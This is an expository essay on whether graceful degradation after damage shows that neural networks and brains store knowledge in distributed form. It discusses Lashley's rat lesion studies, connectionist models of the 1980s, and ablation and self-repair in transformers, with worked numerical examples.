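# Graceful degradation, ablation robustness and self-repair as evidence of distributed storage

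## What damage to a network is supposed to show

Graceful degradation is a gradual fall in a system's performance as damage to it, or error in its input, grows. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists modelled the mind with artificial neural networks and found that many of these networks degraded gracefully. They took this as a sign that a network's knowledge is spread over many connections instead of stored in separate places. Karl Lashley had drawn a similar conclusion decades earlier from rats with damaged brains. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to large language models, which often keep working after parts of them are removed.

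Graceful degradation can suggest distributed storage because, if every fact had its own place, destroying that place should destroy the fact. But several other arrangements also degrade gradually, and some networks that survive the random loss of many parts break down when one particular part is removed. The strength of this evidence depends on what the experimenter damaged, how they measured the result, and what other designs would have done under the same treatment.

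### Units, weights and stored knowledge

A neural network consists of simple elements called units. Each unit has an activity, a number that changes with each input. Connections link the units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A typical unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The network stores what it has learned in the weights, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the outputs are right.

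*Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) introduces its subject with the Jets and Sharks network, which the psychologist James McClelland built in 1981 to store facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs. It has 68 units: 27 for the members, 27 for their names, and 14 for properties such as age group and occupation. Connections join each member's unit to the units for his name and properties. Storage is largely localized, since each member has his own unit, and without it nothing would tie his name to his properties. The network still tolerates faulty input. Bechtel and Abrahamsen entered a description of George as a divorced Jet in his thirties with a junior high education, which fits no member because George is in his twenties. The units for George and for Jim, who has identical properties, still became the most active at 0.31, just ahead of a third man's at 0.30.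 Tolerance of faulty input therefore does not require distributed storage, though writers often group it with tolerance of damage as graceful degradation.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe the other scheme, in which each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. An inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network, but the weights can re-create it from a fragment. Every weight helps to store many patterns, so a particular memory has no single location. The training procedure stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones. They also affect similar patterns, so a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do too.

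To calculate the adding and cancelling, suppose *N* input units feed one output unit and all activities are +1 or −1. The network stores *M* unrelated patterns, and for each pattern it adds to each weight 1/*N* times the product of the input activity and the desired output. When one of the stored patterns comes in, its *N* contributions sum to a signal of size 1 with the correct sign. The other *M* − 1 patterns add random interference with a typical size of √((*M* − 1)/*N*). With 1,000 inputs and 51 patterns, the signal is about 4.5 times as large as the interference, and the output has the wrong sign roughly four times in a million.

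In distributed storage, each item is spread over many weights or units, and each weight or unit helps to store many items. The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished these two properties in 1991, in an analysis that LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises. A representation is *extended* if it uses many units for each item, and representations are *superposed* if the same units or weights hold several items at once. Van Gelder took superposition to be the defining feature of distribution, because many extended representations would not normally be called distributed, such as a mental image laid out point by point over a patch of visual cortex. He also allowed that superposition comes in degrees.

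This matters for lesion studies because resistance to damage comes from extension. If an item is spread over a hundred units, losing one leaves most of the item intact, whether or not those units also store other items. A network that gave each item a separate hundred units would resist scattered damage too. Gradual failure thus bears most directly on extension, the half of the idea that van Gelder found less distinctive.

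Whether storage looks distributed also depends on what counts as an item. In the Jets and Sharks network, the unit for "Jet" serves 15 members, and each member's description is spread over several property units. The property units therefore look distributed in both senses if the items are members, but not if the items are properties, because each property has a single unit to itself.

### Localization and integration

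Whether a system stores its knowledge in one place or many is a separate question from whether its parts do separate jobs. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied how biologists settle the second question. They describe two working assumptions, decomposition (the system's overall activity divides into component tasks) and localization (particular components carry out those tasks). Scientists proceed as if both were true, but sometimes the assumptions are false.

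Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, illustrates the range of results with the history of research on language in the brain. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is a *simple localization*, which assigns one activity to one part. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. This is a *complex localization*, in which the parts work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. Researchers often then discover feedback, through which later parts modulate earlier ones, and the model becomes an *integrated system*. Bechtel's example is a 1991 map of the macaque monkey's visual system, with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. The regions still have different tasks, such as processing colour, shape and movement, but none works in isolation.

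The underlying idea comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, and Bechtel explains it in a later chapter, *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*. In a *nearly decomposable* system, each part behaves roughly independently of the others over short times and depends on them only in aggregate over long ones. Simon pictured a building with well but not perfectly insulated rooms. Each room quickly settles to an even temperature of its own, and the whole building does so much later. Integration is a departure from this condition. In the strict sense, which matters most for interpreting lesions, a system is integrated if what one part contributes depends so much on the others that we cannot assign functions to parts one by one. Bechtel uses the word in a weaker sense, in which the parts of an integrated system still have identifiable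 tasks.

Bechtel and Richardson put connectionist networks at the far end of the range, beyond feedback systems, among cases where an explanation of the mechanism may have to do without functional decomposition and localization. The units of such a network all do much the same simple thing, so no unit's function resembles a step of the task, and the network's abilities come from the pattern of connections. This is a fair description of some connectionist networks but not all, as Bechtel pointed out four years later with a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991. It contained three small networks and a fourth that selected among them. During learning, one network came to locate a letter and another to identify it, without the designers assigning those tasks.

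Distributed storage and integration are easily confused, but each can occur without the other. In the memory described above, every weight holds a trace of all 51 patterns, which is about as distributed as storage can be. But the parts are not integrated at all, because each connection adds the same amount to the output unit's sum whatever the other connections do. A steam engine's centrifugal governor is integrated but not distributed. Its spinning arms rise with the engine's speed, and a linkage turns their angle into an adjustment of the steam valve. Each part has one function and continually affects the rest, so removing any of them ends the regulation. Hinton and colleagues saw no conflict between distributed storage and localized function. They expected different modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each, an arrangement they called "local at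 a global scale but global at a local scale."

### From damage to design

An experimenter damages a system and finds that performance falls gradually as the damage grows, and that no particular ability vanishes. The experimenter reasons that if each item had its own place, the damage would have wiped out some items and left the rest untouched, and so concludes that the system stores the items in distributed form.

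Distributed storage predicts the observation. If a random fraction *p* of the connections in the 1,000-input memory is removed, the signal shrinks to 1 − *p* of its original size and the interference to √(1 − *p*), so the ratio of signal to interference falls only to √(1 − *p*) of its original value. With half the connections gone, the ratio is still about 3.2, and the output is wrong about eight times in ten thousand. With nine tenths gone, it is wrong about eight times in a hundred.

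But a prediction that comes true supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the same result was less likely under its rivals. If gradual decline had a probability of 0.95 under distributed storage and 0.9 under some other design, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of distributed storage over that design by only about 1.06. Four rivals come up often.

A system can degrade gracefully without sharing storage between items if it keeps spare copies of each item in separate places. With three copies of everything, randomly destroying a fifth of the system loses less than 1% of the items. Destroying half loses an eighth of them, and destroying four fifths loses about half, so losses rise smoothly with damage.

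Networks often have more units than their task needs, and many units may support abilities that the experimenter did not test. Removing these units barely lowers the test score because they contributed little to it.

A coarse measure can miss the effects of damage. A language model gives every possible next word a score and, in the simplest setting, picks the highest. If damage cuts the right answer's lead over its nearest rival from seven points to one, accuracy does not change. An average can also make the complete loss of some facts look like graceful degradation. If a network stored 1,000 facts, each in its own unit, then removing a tenth of the units one by one would erase 100 facts outright, but the average score would fall only gradually, to 90%.

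When part of a system is damaged, the rest may change what it does. Brains reorganise over weeks, while later components in a trained network can respond immediately, without learning, because their input has changed. Language model researchers call this self-repair when it reduces the effect of the damage. When the rest of the system compensates in this way, the measured deficit understates what the missing part did in the intact system.

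The trouble with compensation is a special case of a problem that the neuropsychologist Martha Farah had examined in patients. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, used the term *locality assumption* for the premise that undamaged components go on working just as they did before. An investigator can infer a part's function directly from the deficit that follows its loss only if this premise holds. Farah argued that it is probably false in general, and that three selective impairments, including a loss of knowledge about living things, make better sense without it. Intact parts may compensate for the missing one, so that the deficit understates what it did. They may also malfunction because they now receive too little input or abnormal input, in which case the deficit exaggerates what the missing part did.

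*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary in the same journal issue, pointed out that giving up the locality assumption does not commit anyone to distributed storage, since a system with one unit per item can still have plenty of interaction between its units. Farah's case also rested partly on networks that showed selective deficits after damage although their design was supposedly distributed. According to LibreTexts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone objected in 2005 that nobody had examined the inside of these networks to confirm that they were distributed. They trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units (those between input and output) did, and removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function, the more severe and specific the deficit. How distributed a network is therefore has to be investigated rather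 than inferred from its type of architecture.

### Kinds of damage

Biologists usually speak of lesions, while researchers who study modern models speak of *ablation*, which means deliberately removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the part. *Random* damage removes weights or units without regard to what they do. *Chosen* damage follows some estimate of importance, as in pruning, where engineers remove the parts that a network seems to need least. *Worst-case* damage targets the parts whose loss harms performance most. Results from one kind of damage are a poor guide to the effects of another. If a network of 10,000 units contains a single indispensable one, an experimenter who deletes 100 units at random will miss it 99 times in 100 and may well conclude that the network is robust.

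In a computer model, the experimenter must also choose what replaces the part's output. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the part's average output over many inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. If a part's output normally stays near 5 and is never zero, zero ablation may make later components malfunction because the value is unusual, not because they lack information. Averages and resampled values are closer to what those components normally receive, though a resampled value can introduce misleading information from the other input.

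### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent experiments use transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each position in the text a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and it is updated as it passes through a series of layers. Each layer normally contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head at one position scores the positions before it, takes information from those with high scores and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary units that processes each position separately and also adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every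 possible next token. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a rival is the *logit margin*, which registers damage that accuracy can miss.

Because each component adds to the stream rather than replacing it, ablating a head leaves everything else in the stream available to later layers. That alone makes a transformer more likely to keep working after losing a part than a chain in which each component receives only the previous one's output. Ablating a component also has two effects. It removes the component's own contribution to the final vector, which is the *direct effect*. It also changes the input to every later component that read that contribution, so their outputs may change too, for better or worse. Assuming locality means ignoring these later changes, which an experimenter can measure in a transformer.

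## Lashley's rats and the first simulated lesions

Karl Lashley trained as a zoologist and moved into psychology while at Johns Hopkins University. He learned brain surgery from Shepherd Ivory Franz, who was then studying the effects of brain lesions in patients and animals (Beach, 1961, *Karl Spencer Lashley*). He used this surgery to test the leading theory of habit, which he compared to a telephone system in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930). On that theory, learning a habit connects certain sense organs to certain muscles through certain nerve cells, so destroying those cells should abolish the habit.

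### Mazes, lesions and errors

In one of his best-known experiments, published in 1929, Lashley trained rats on Maze III, an enclosed maze with eight blind alleys. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) reprints the procedure. Each rat ran the maze once on the first day and five times a day after that, until it made ten runs in a row without an error. It then rested for ten days and relearned the maze to the same standard, which showed how much a healthy rat forgets. Lashley next destroyed part of its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, waited another ten days and retrained it for up to 150 runs. He measured the loss of the habit by any increase in errors compared with the first relearning.

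In other experiments, Lashley operated on the rats before training them. These rats had no memory of the maze to lose, so their errors show how well a damaged brain learns and are only indirect evidence of where a healthy brain stores what it has learned.

The largest experiment was of this second type. In 1933 Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, reported on 127 rats with lesions and 60 intact ones. Electrical contacts in the maze floor recorded errors automatically. After training, the experimenters sliced each brain, reconstructed the lesion from the slices and measured it as a percentage of the cortex, without looking at the rat's scores. All but two of the operated rats ran a maze with eight blind alleys, where each had up to 100 runs to make ten in a row without an error. Forty-seven of them failed. On average, errors rose steeply with the size of the lesion:

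| Cortex destroyed | Average errors, leaving out the first run |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |
| 50% or more | 950 |

The last two groups contained few animals. Lashley and Wiley fitted the curve *E* = 38.39*e*^(0.0698*L*), where *E* is the number of errors and *L* the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double for roughly every ten percentage points of cortex destroyed. Earlier, smaller experiments had suggested that damage had little effect below a threshold of 15 to 20%, but the new data showed no jump in errors there.

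Individual rats' error counts followed lesion size much less closely than the averages did. One rat that had lost 44% of its cortex made 99 errors, while another that had lost 42% made 1,144. Lashley and Wiley listed 14 rats that did far better than others with equally large lesions, and for almost all of them found a rat with a nearly identical lesion and a poor record. Neither the location nor the depth of the damage explained the difference.

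### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley summed up his results in two principles, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definitions. *Equipotentiality* concerns the location of damage and is "the apparent capacity of any intact part" to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. *Mass action* concerns the amount of damage, which may reduce the efficiency of a whole complex function "in proportion to the extent of brain injury". The French physiologist Pierre Flourens had already put forward both ideas in the 1820s, according to *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*.

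Lashley applied the principles to only some of the brain's functions. Lashley and Wiley collected 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier experiments, which fell into two clusters. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three lay in between. The correlation for learning a maze with eight blind alleys was 0.86, in the high cluster. Pattern vision was in the low cluster because it depended on a critical area, and a rat either kept the ability or lost it. Some of the other correlations were low because the lesions had no effect on the task. For example, no cortical lesion affected how quickly rats learned to open a puzzle box with two platforms.

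Even a single task could fall into both clusters. The size of a lesion in the visual cortex mattered for keeping the habit of telling light from darkness, but hardly at all for acquiring it. In rats that had learned the task before the operation, lesion size correlated at 0.72 with difficulty in relearning it. In rats that first learned it after the operation, the correlation was 0.08.

The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker than the evidence for mass action. Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose lesions lay mostly in one area and covered about 16% of the cortex on average. Rats with damage to the motor, touch and visual areas made similar numbers of errors (154, 173 and 157), but those with damage to the auditory area made only 92. With 11 to 14 rats in each group, the difference was not statistically secure, and Lashley and Wiley called their data on exact equivalence "inconclusive".

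Even perfect equivalence would not have settled how the brain stores a habit. Lashley acknowledged in 1930 that if the loss of a habit depends on the size of a lesion and not on its place, then either no cells specialise in the habit or the specialised cells are "widely and uniformly scattered". In the second case, each cell could have a fixed function and the curve relating loss to lesion size would look the same. A few sentences later, he took the link between retention and the amount of surviving tissue to mean that memory could not be a function of individual cells, although the second possibility undercuts that conclusion.

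### Localized parts and a graded curve

Critics had a simpler explanation for the maze results. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, and each of these senses has its own area of cortex. A small lesion may remove one sense and leave the rat to rely on the others, while a larger lesion removes several. Performance therefore declines gradually as lesions get larger, even though each function has a definite location.

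This explanation can reproduce the actual numbers. Suppose the cortex consists of ten equal areas, each with a different job in maze learning, and losing any one of them doubles the errors. Losing any two then multiplies the errors by four, and losing any three multiplies them by eight. This is almost exactly the curve that Lashley and Wiley fitted to their rats' data, and the location of the damage does not matter. Both of Lashley's principles therefore appear to hold in a completely localized system.

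Lashley answered the version of this argument that relies on the senses. Depriving a rat of a sense slowed its learning much less than destroying the matching area of cortex did. Lashley and Wiley took this to rule out the idea that each rat relied mainly on one localized sense. The result does show that the visual cortex does more for a rat in a maze than provide sight, but its other functions could be localized too. For example, the visual area might help the rat keep track of where it is, while the motor area helps it remember the order of turns. Lashley and Wiley considered a possibility of this kind and set it aside for lack of direct evidence, but that lack doesn't rule it out.

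Their comparison of rats with damage to only one area is harder to explain away. Lesion size still correlated with errors at 0.66 for the motor area, 0.58 for the touch area and 0.36 for the visual area, though at only 0.07 for the auditory area. If each area either worked or failed as a whole, lesion size should have mattered little once the area had stopped working. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that at least some areas degrade gradually, as one would expect if functions are localized in areas and each area spreads its work over many cells.

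### Retests on Maze III

The more direct test is to compare lesions of equal size in different places. Thomas reanalysed Lashley's 1929 retention data, sorting the rats by the location of their lesions as well as the size. Lashley had found no significant loss of the habit in any rat with less than 10% of its cortex destroyed, and serious loss only rarely below 15%. Five rats had lesions of 9.7 to 11.0%, all in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the brain, and they made significantly more errors after surgery. Among rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9%, the five with damage to that region also got worse, while four with little or no damage there did not. Some rats lost as much as 31% of their cortex and still made few errors. Their lesions had largely spared the parietal part of the region.

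Lashley had noticed the spared area but dismissed it because it was also intact in many rats that had lost the habit. Thomas replied that an area can matter more than others without being the only one that matters. He also found that five rats with lesions of under 5% in the same region showed no loss, which supported Lashley's view that the amount of damage mattered too.

Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, then repeated the experiment. They trained 22 rats on Maze III following Lashley's procedure, tested their memory after ten days and divided them into groups that had remembered about equally well. Six rats had tissue removed from the parietal cortex, six from the middle of the frontal cortex and five from the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. The other five had a sham operation, in which the surgeon drilled through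 the skull but left the brain alone.

Ten days later, the rats with parietal and middle-frontal lesions made significantly more errors than before. Those with lesions at the frontal pole made slightly fewer, as did the sham-operated rats. The parietal lesions covered only 5 to 10% of the cortex, and frontal-pole lesions of similar size had no measurable effect. Equipotentiality therefore fails for the task that had seemed to support it best. The deficits were small, however, compared with those Lashley saw after lesions of more than 15%, so the experiment is weaker evidence against mass action than against equipotentiality. It does not show that the parietal cortex stores the route, because a rat might also make errors if it can no longer use landmarks.

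### Wood's lesions to a model memory

Experimenters know in advance how a simulated network stores what it learns, but not how a rat's brain stores a maze. In *Variations on a Theme by Lashley* (1978), C. C. Wood lesioned a model of memory that James Anderson, Jack Silverstein, Stephen Ritz and Randall Jones had published the year before. Anderson and Silverstein conceded in *Reply to Grossberg* (1978) that the model greatly simplified the nervous system, but its simplicity helped Wood because its storage was clearly distributed. The model learns by the same rule as the 1,000-input memory in the previous section, with many output units instead of one, so every association leaves a trace across the whole set of weights.

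Damage to this one network produced some results that looked like mass action, where the deficit grew with the size of the lesion, and others that looked like localization, where a lesion in one place caused a specific loss.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Take eight input units, each connected to all of eight output units, and store four items in the 64 weights. Each item pairs a pattern of +1s and −1s over the inputs with another over the outputs. The four output patterns are orthogonal, meaning that any two of them agree on exactly half the units. The input patterns are these:

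| Item | Activity of input units 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A | + + + + + + + + |
| B | − + + + + + + + |
| C | + + + + − − − − |
| D | + + + + − − − + |

When a pattern comes in, the network produces a mixture of the four stored outputs. Each output is weighted by the overlap between its own input pattern and the incoming one, which is the number of units on which the two agree minus the number on which they differ. Pattern A has an overlap of 8 with itself, 6 with B, 0 with C and 2 with D. The network gets all four items right if its answer is the stored output with the largest weight.

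Removing input unit 1 eliminates the only difference between patterns A and B, so each now has an overlap of 7 with both, and the network can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It can still tell C from D, by an overlap of 7 to 5. Removing unit 8 instead makes C and D indistinguishable but leaves A and B distinguishable. Neuropsychologists call this a *double dissociation*: one lesion harms the first task and spares the second, and another lesion does the reverse. The network has no separate mechanisms, because every weight contains a contribution from all four items, yet it shows the result that neuropsychologists have often taken as a sign of them.

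Removing any one of the other six input units changes no answers. But averaged over all possible lesions of each size, accuracy falls smoothly, to 94% with one unit gone, 88% with two, 73% with four and 54% with six, reaching chance (25%) only when no inputs are left. An experimenter who published these averages would report mass action, while one who compared lesions of units 1 and 8 would report two localized abilities. So a distributed store can produce a selective loss, and ten localized areas can produce a graded curve.

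Dean disputed Wood's interpretation in a 1980 comment, *Recapitulation of a Theme by Lashley?*, and Wood replied the same year. One could argue that the lesions were not misleading, because unit 1 is the only unit that carries the difference between A and B, and removing it showed this. On this view the network does have a localized function, and the mistake is to confuse the place that distinguishes two memories with the place that stores them. That seems right, but drawing the distinction requires the table of input patterns, which someone who lesions a real brain does not have. Without it, they could not rule out a separate store for A and B, which would produce the same deficits.

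The example also depends on the network's small size. With only eight inputs, a single unit can carry everything that distinguishes two items and so behave like a module, which is much less likely when the information is spread across thousands of units. But Chater and Ganis (1991) argued that double dissociations can appear even in a fully distributed system, and that in a modular system they can mislead researchers about what the modules are.

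The location of a lesion can also matter in larger patterns of damage. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, simulated damage to a distributed network and found that lesions on both sides did far more harm than lesions of the same total size on one side. People and animals often show the same pattern. An experimenter who saw equal lesions have such unequal effects would be right to reject equipotentiality in this network, but might well wrongly reject distributed storage with it.

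## The networks of 1986 that failed gradually

Eight years after Wood's simulated lesions, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the best-known statement of connectionism. They and their research group modelled memory, perception and language with networks of simple units, and they listed graceful degradation among the attractions of such networks. They counted Lashley as a forerunner but thought he had overstated equipotentiality. They had an advantage over him because they could read every weight in their networks.

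The book uses "graceful degradation" to describe tolerance of faulty cues, tolerance of lost units, and the slow decline of a damaged brain. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

### Faulty cues and a missing fact

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, first applies the term "graceful degradation" to the Jets and Sharks network, which gives each gang member his own unit. There the term refers to how the network handles faulty cues, not damage. Retrieval fails only when an error makes the cue fit another member better.

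The book thus introduced graceful degradation as a property of a network with largely localized storage. The chapter's reading network has similarly localized storage, with one unit for each letter in each position and one for each four-letter word. If the last letter of WORK is partly hidden and could be K or R, the unit for WORK becomes more active than any other word unit and feeds activity back to K. The network can even restore the second letter of YEAD, which is not a word. When that letter could be E or F, the units for YEAR, BEAD and other near matches together support E.

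The loss of a stored fact can also go unnoticed in a localized store. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton simulated their network without the connection recording that Lance, one of the Jets, is a burglar. Lance's other properties activated the units of men who resembled him, and because these men were burglars, the network filled in the right occupation. The answer came from facts stored about other people, but an experimenter who had cut the connection would have found no deficit and might have concluded that the network stored the fact in several places. The same process would give the wrong occupation for a burglar who resembled a group of bookies.

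### A brain with no critical neuron

In a later chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland observed that in disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, performance deteriorates gradually as neurons die, with "no single critical point where performance breaks down". They contrasted this with a computer program that has one faulty instruction, which has no effect until the program reaches it and then makes the whole process fail. They wrote that gradual decline is a natural property of networks like theirs.

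This is a reasonable argument against modelling the mind as an ordinary serial program, which would usually fail suddenly. It is a much weaker argument for distributed storage, because other designs also fail gradually. Redundancy is one reason they do, and the same passage calls the brain "highly redundant". Rumelhart and McClelland also accepted that regions of the brain may have fairly specific roles, and said the gradual decline happens within regions. Even on their account, gradual decline is weak evidence about whether different regions do different jobs. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later objected that resistance to damage depends on how a machine is built, not on whether it processes symbols.

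### Rose and steak

The opening chapter also includes a worked example of a network small enough to check by hand. The network learns to predict how an object smells from how it looks. Four input units represent the object's appearance, four output units represent its smell, and no single unit represents the whole object.

| Object | Sight (input units 1 to 4) | Smell (output units 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
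| Rose | + − − + | − − + + |
| Steak | − + − + | − + + − |

The learning rule is the one from the 1,000-input memory. For each object, every weight gains a quarter of the product of the input activity and the desired output activity. Adding the contributions from the two objects gives these weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ |
| Output 2 | −½ | +½ | 0 | 0 |
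| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| Output 4 | +½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |

The two sights agree on two units and differ on two, so they are uncorrelated and the network reproduces both smells perfectly. Each of the 16 weights combines contributions from both objects. In eight of them the contributions cancel, so cutting those connections would change nothing.

McClelland and colleagues pointed out that if one input is missing, every output still has the right sign, though the outputs are weaker. They added that the same happens when damage removes whole units or random sets of connections. This is often true, but it depends on which units are missing:

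| Input units removed | Output for rose | Output for steak |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| 1 | −1, −½, +1, +½ | −1, +½, +1, −½ |
| 1 and 3 | −½, −½, +½, +½ | −½, +½, +½, −½ |
| 1 and 2 | −1, 0, +1, 0 | −1, 0, +1, 0 |

Without input units 1 and 2, the network gives the same response to a rose and a steak, because the two sights differ only on those units. Removing units 3 and 4 silences two outputs but leaves the other two at full strength, which is enough to tell the objects apart. Removing any of the other four possible pairs halves every output. If a pair were removed at random, the network would therefore still distinguish rose from steak five times out of six.

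Like the 1,000-input memory, this network is distributed but not integrated. When the input is a rose, input unit 1 adds −½ to output 2 and +½ to output 4 whatever the other units are doing. Farah's locality assumption therefore holds perfectly, and removing units 1 and 3 together changes the outputs by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

A cruder measurement would hide this. Suppose the experimenter tests only whether the network can tell the two objects apart. It still can after losing either unit 1 or unit 2, but not after losing both. The surviving unit does exactly what it did before, and its contribution was already large enough to give the right answer, but the experimenter could wrongly conclude that each unit takes over when the other is lost.

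Another kind of lesion leaves all the units in place and removes a pattern across them. For any sight, we calculate its match with the rose by multiplying the two patterns unit by unit, adding the four products and dividing by four. We then subtract that multiple of the rose pattern from the input. The rose's match with itself is 1, so the subtraction leaves nothing of it. The steak's match with the rose is 0, so the steak passes through unchanged. The network loses the rose entirely and keeps all of the steak, which removing input units could not achieve. Knowledge of the rose is spread over the units but occupies a single direction in the space of their activities.

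The example also shows that losing input units reveals little about storage. Suppose a second network has two units between its inputs and outputs, one for the rose and one for the steak. Each unit is activated according to how well the incoming sight matches its object, and it produces that object's smell at the same strength. Without input 1, the sight of a rose activates the rose unit at ¾ and the steak unit at ¼. The two smells add up to −1, −½, +1, +½, as in the first network. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so no lesion of the input units can distinguish them. The experimenter has to damage what lies between the inputs and outputs to find the difference. Removing the second network's rose unit erases the rose association but leaves the steak association intact.

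### How full the memory is

In a more mathematical chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's book, McClelland analysed a memory whose connections are either on or off. Storing a pair of patterns switches on every connection between an active input unit and an active output unit. He calculated how well the signals reaching the output units distinguish the units that should be active from the units that should not. When damage removes connections at random, this separation shrinks with the square root of the fraction of connections remaining, as in the 1,000-input memory.

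Following an earlier analysis by David Willshaw, McClelland wrote that the tolerance of such memories for degraded input is "really just a matter of their redundancy". He did not present this robustness as an automatic result of distributed storage. If a network stores as many items as it can while just meeting some standard of accuracy, any damage will push it below that standard. To still meet the standard after damage, it must store fewer items than it could hold.

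The four-unit network shows the effect clearly if it learns to reproduce each sight instead of predicting a smell. With only the rose and the steak stored, losing input 1 halves output 1. Patterns of this length allow up to four uncorrelated items. If the network learns all four, the contributions cancel on every connection except the one from each input to its own output, so losing input 1 reduces output 1 to zero. The learning rule is the same in both cases, and every item has contributed to each weight, but the network storing four items has no spare capacity. Gradual failure may therefore reflect how lightly loaded a network is.

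### One missing unit and another word's meaning

In the book's chapter on learning in networks with random elements, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski treated reliability as a design problem. They wanted a system in which no single component was crucial. They acknowledged that giving each item many identical units would achieve this, but objected that the copies waste capacity while the system is intact. They argued that distributed storage offers comparable protection while letting every unit do something different. They were arguing from a network's design to its robustness, not using robustness as evidence of distributed storage.

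They tested the idea on a network that links written words to meanings. Hinton and colleagues also describe this network. It has 30 units for letters, 20 middle units and 30 units for features of meaning. The letter units form three groups of ten, one for each position in a three-letter word. They invented 20 words and gave each a random set of features, so a word's spelling doesn't help predict its meaning. Each unit switches on with a probability that depends on its input, and the network settles on an answer as the randomness falls. After 5,000 rounds of training, the network produced exactly the right features 99.3% of the time, or 99.9% if it settled more slowly.

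Hinton and Sejnowski then removed the 20 middle units one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and tested every word 25 times with each unit missing. The network failed in 140 of the 10,000 tests. Removing a unit typically made errors slightly more common for several words instead of making the network lose one word completely.

The spread of failures across several words matters more than their total. With 20 middle units and 20 words, the network could have given each word its own unit. Each removal would then have destroyed one word in 20, causing about 500 failures and leaving an average accuracy of 95%. The distributed network scored 98.6%. Both averages look robust, and neither alone shows how the network stores its words. The designs differ much more clearly in whether the failures after each removal fall on a single word. The fall from 99.9% to 98.6% also looks milder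 than it was, since errors became about 14 times as common.

Performance declined slightly on average, but in 83 of the 140 failures the network produced the exact meaning of another word. This happened because the meaning units are connected to one another, and Hinton and Sejnowski had trained those connections on the 20 meanings before adding the rest of the network. The meaning units correct a slightly wrong signal from the middle units, but if the signal is badly wrong, they may settle on a different word. The wrong word usually shared one letter with the right one, while most pairs of words on the list shared none. Its meaning was also a little closer than average, differing on 9.3 features instead of 10.3.

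Some of the network's robustness came from spreading each word over several middle units, and some from later correction among the meaning units. The count of 140 failures does not show how much each contributed. Repeating the test after cutting the connections among the meaning units would help separate the two effects.

The damage was also mild, since each test removed only a twentieth of the middle layer. A small loss can be harmless for reasons unrelated to distribution. Hinton and Sejnowski trained another network to recognise whether a row of dots had shifted left, shifted right or stayed in place, and five of its 24 middle units did almost nothing useful. A unit removed at random from that network would have had about a one-in-five chance of being one of these. Hinton and Sejnowski also retrained the word network after damaging it, and the way it recovered is a more specific sign of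 shared storage.

### Feldman's compact codes

The computer scientist Feldman (1986) proposed in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that the brain represents each concept with a small group of perhaps 3 to 100 neurons, and that these groups overlap. He argued that the brain could use neither one unit per item nor storage spread over the whole network.

The usual objection to giving each concept one neuron was that neurons die. Feldman put the loss at about 100,000 a day out of 100 billion, so such a brain would lose some concepts at random. He replied that keeping three or five copies of each concept, placed some distance apart, would solve the problem without changing the rest of the design. He estimated the chance of losing two copies of a concept in a lifetime at about one in ten million. That is far too low if the losses accumulate. At his rate, about 2.5% of neurons die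 in 70 years, and roughly one concept in 500 would lose two of its three copies. But only about one in 60,000 would lose all three, which still supports his conclusion that a brain with localized storage and a few spare copies could survive normal cell death with hardly any loss.

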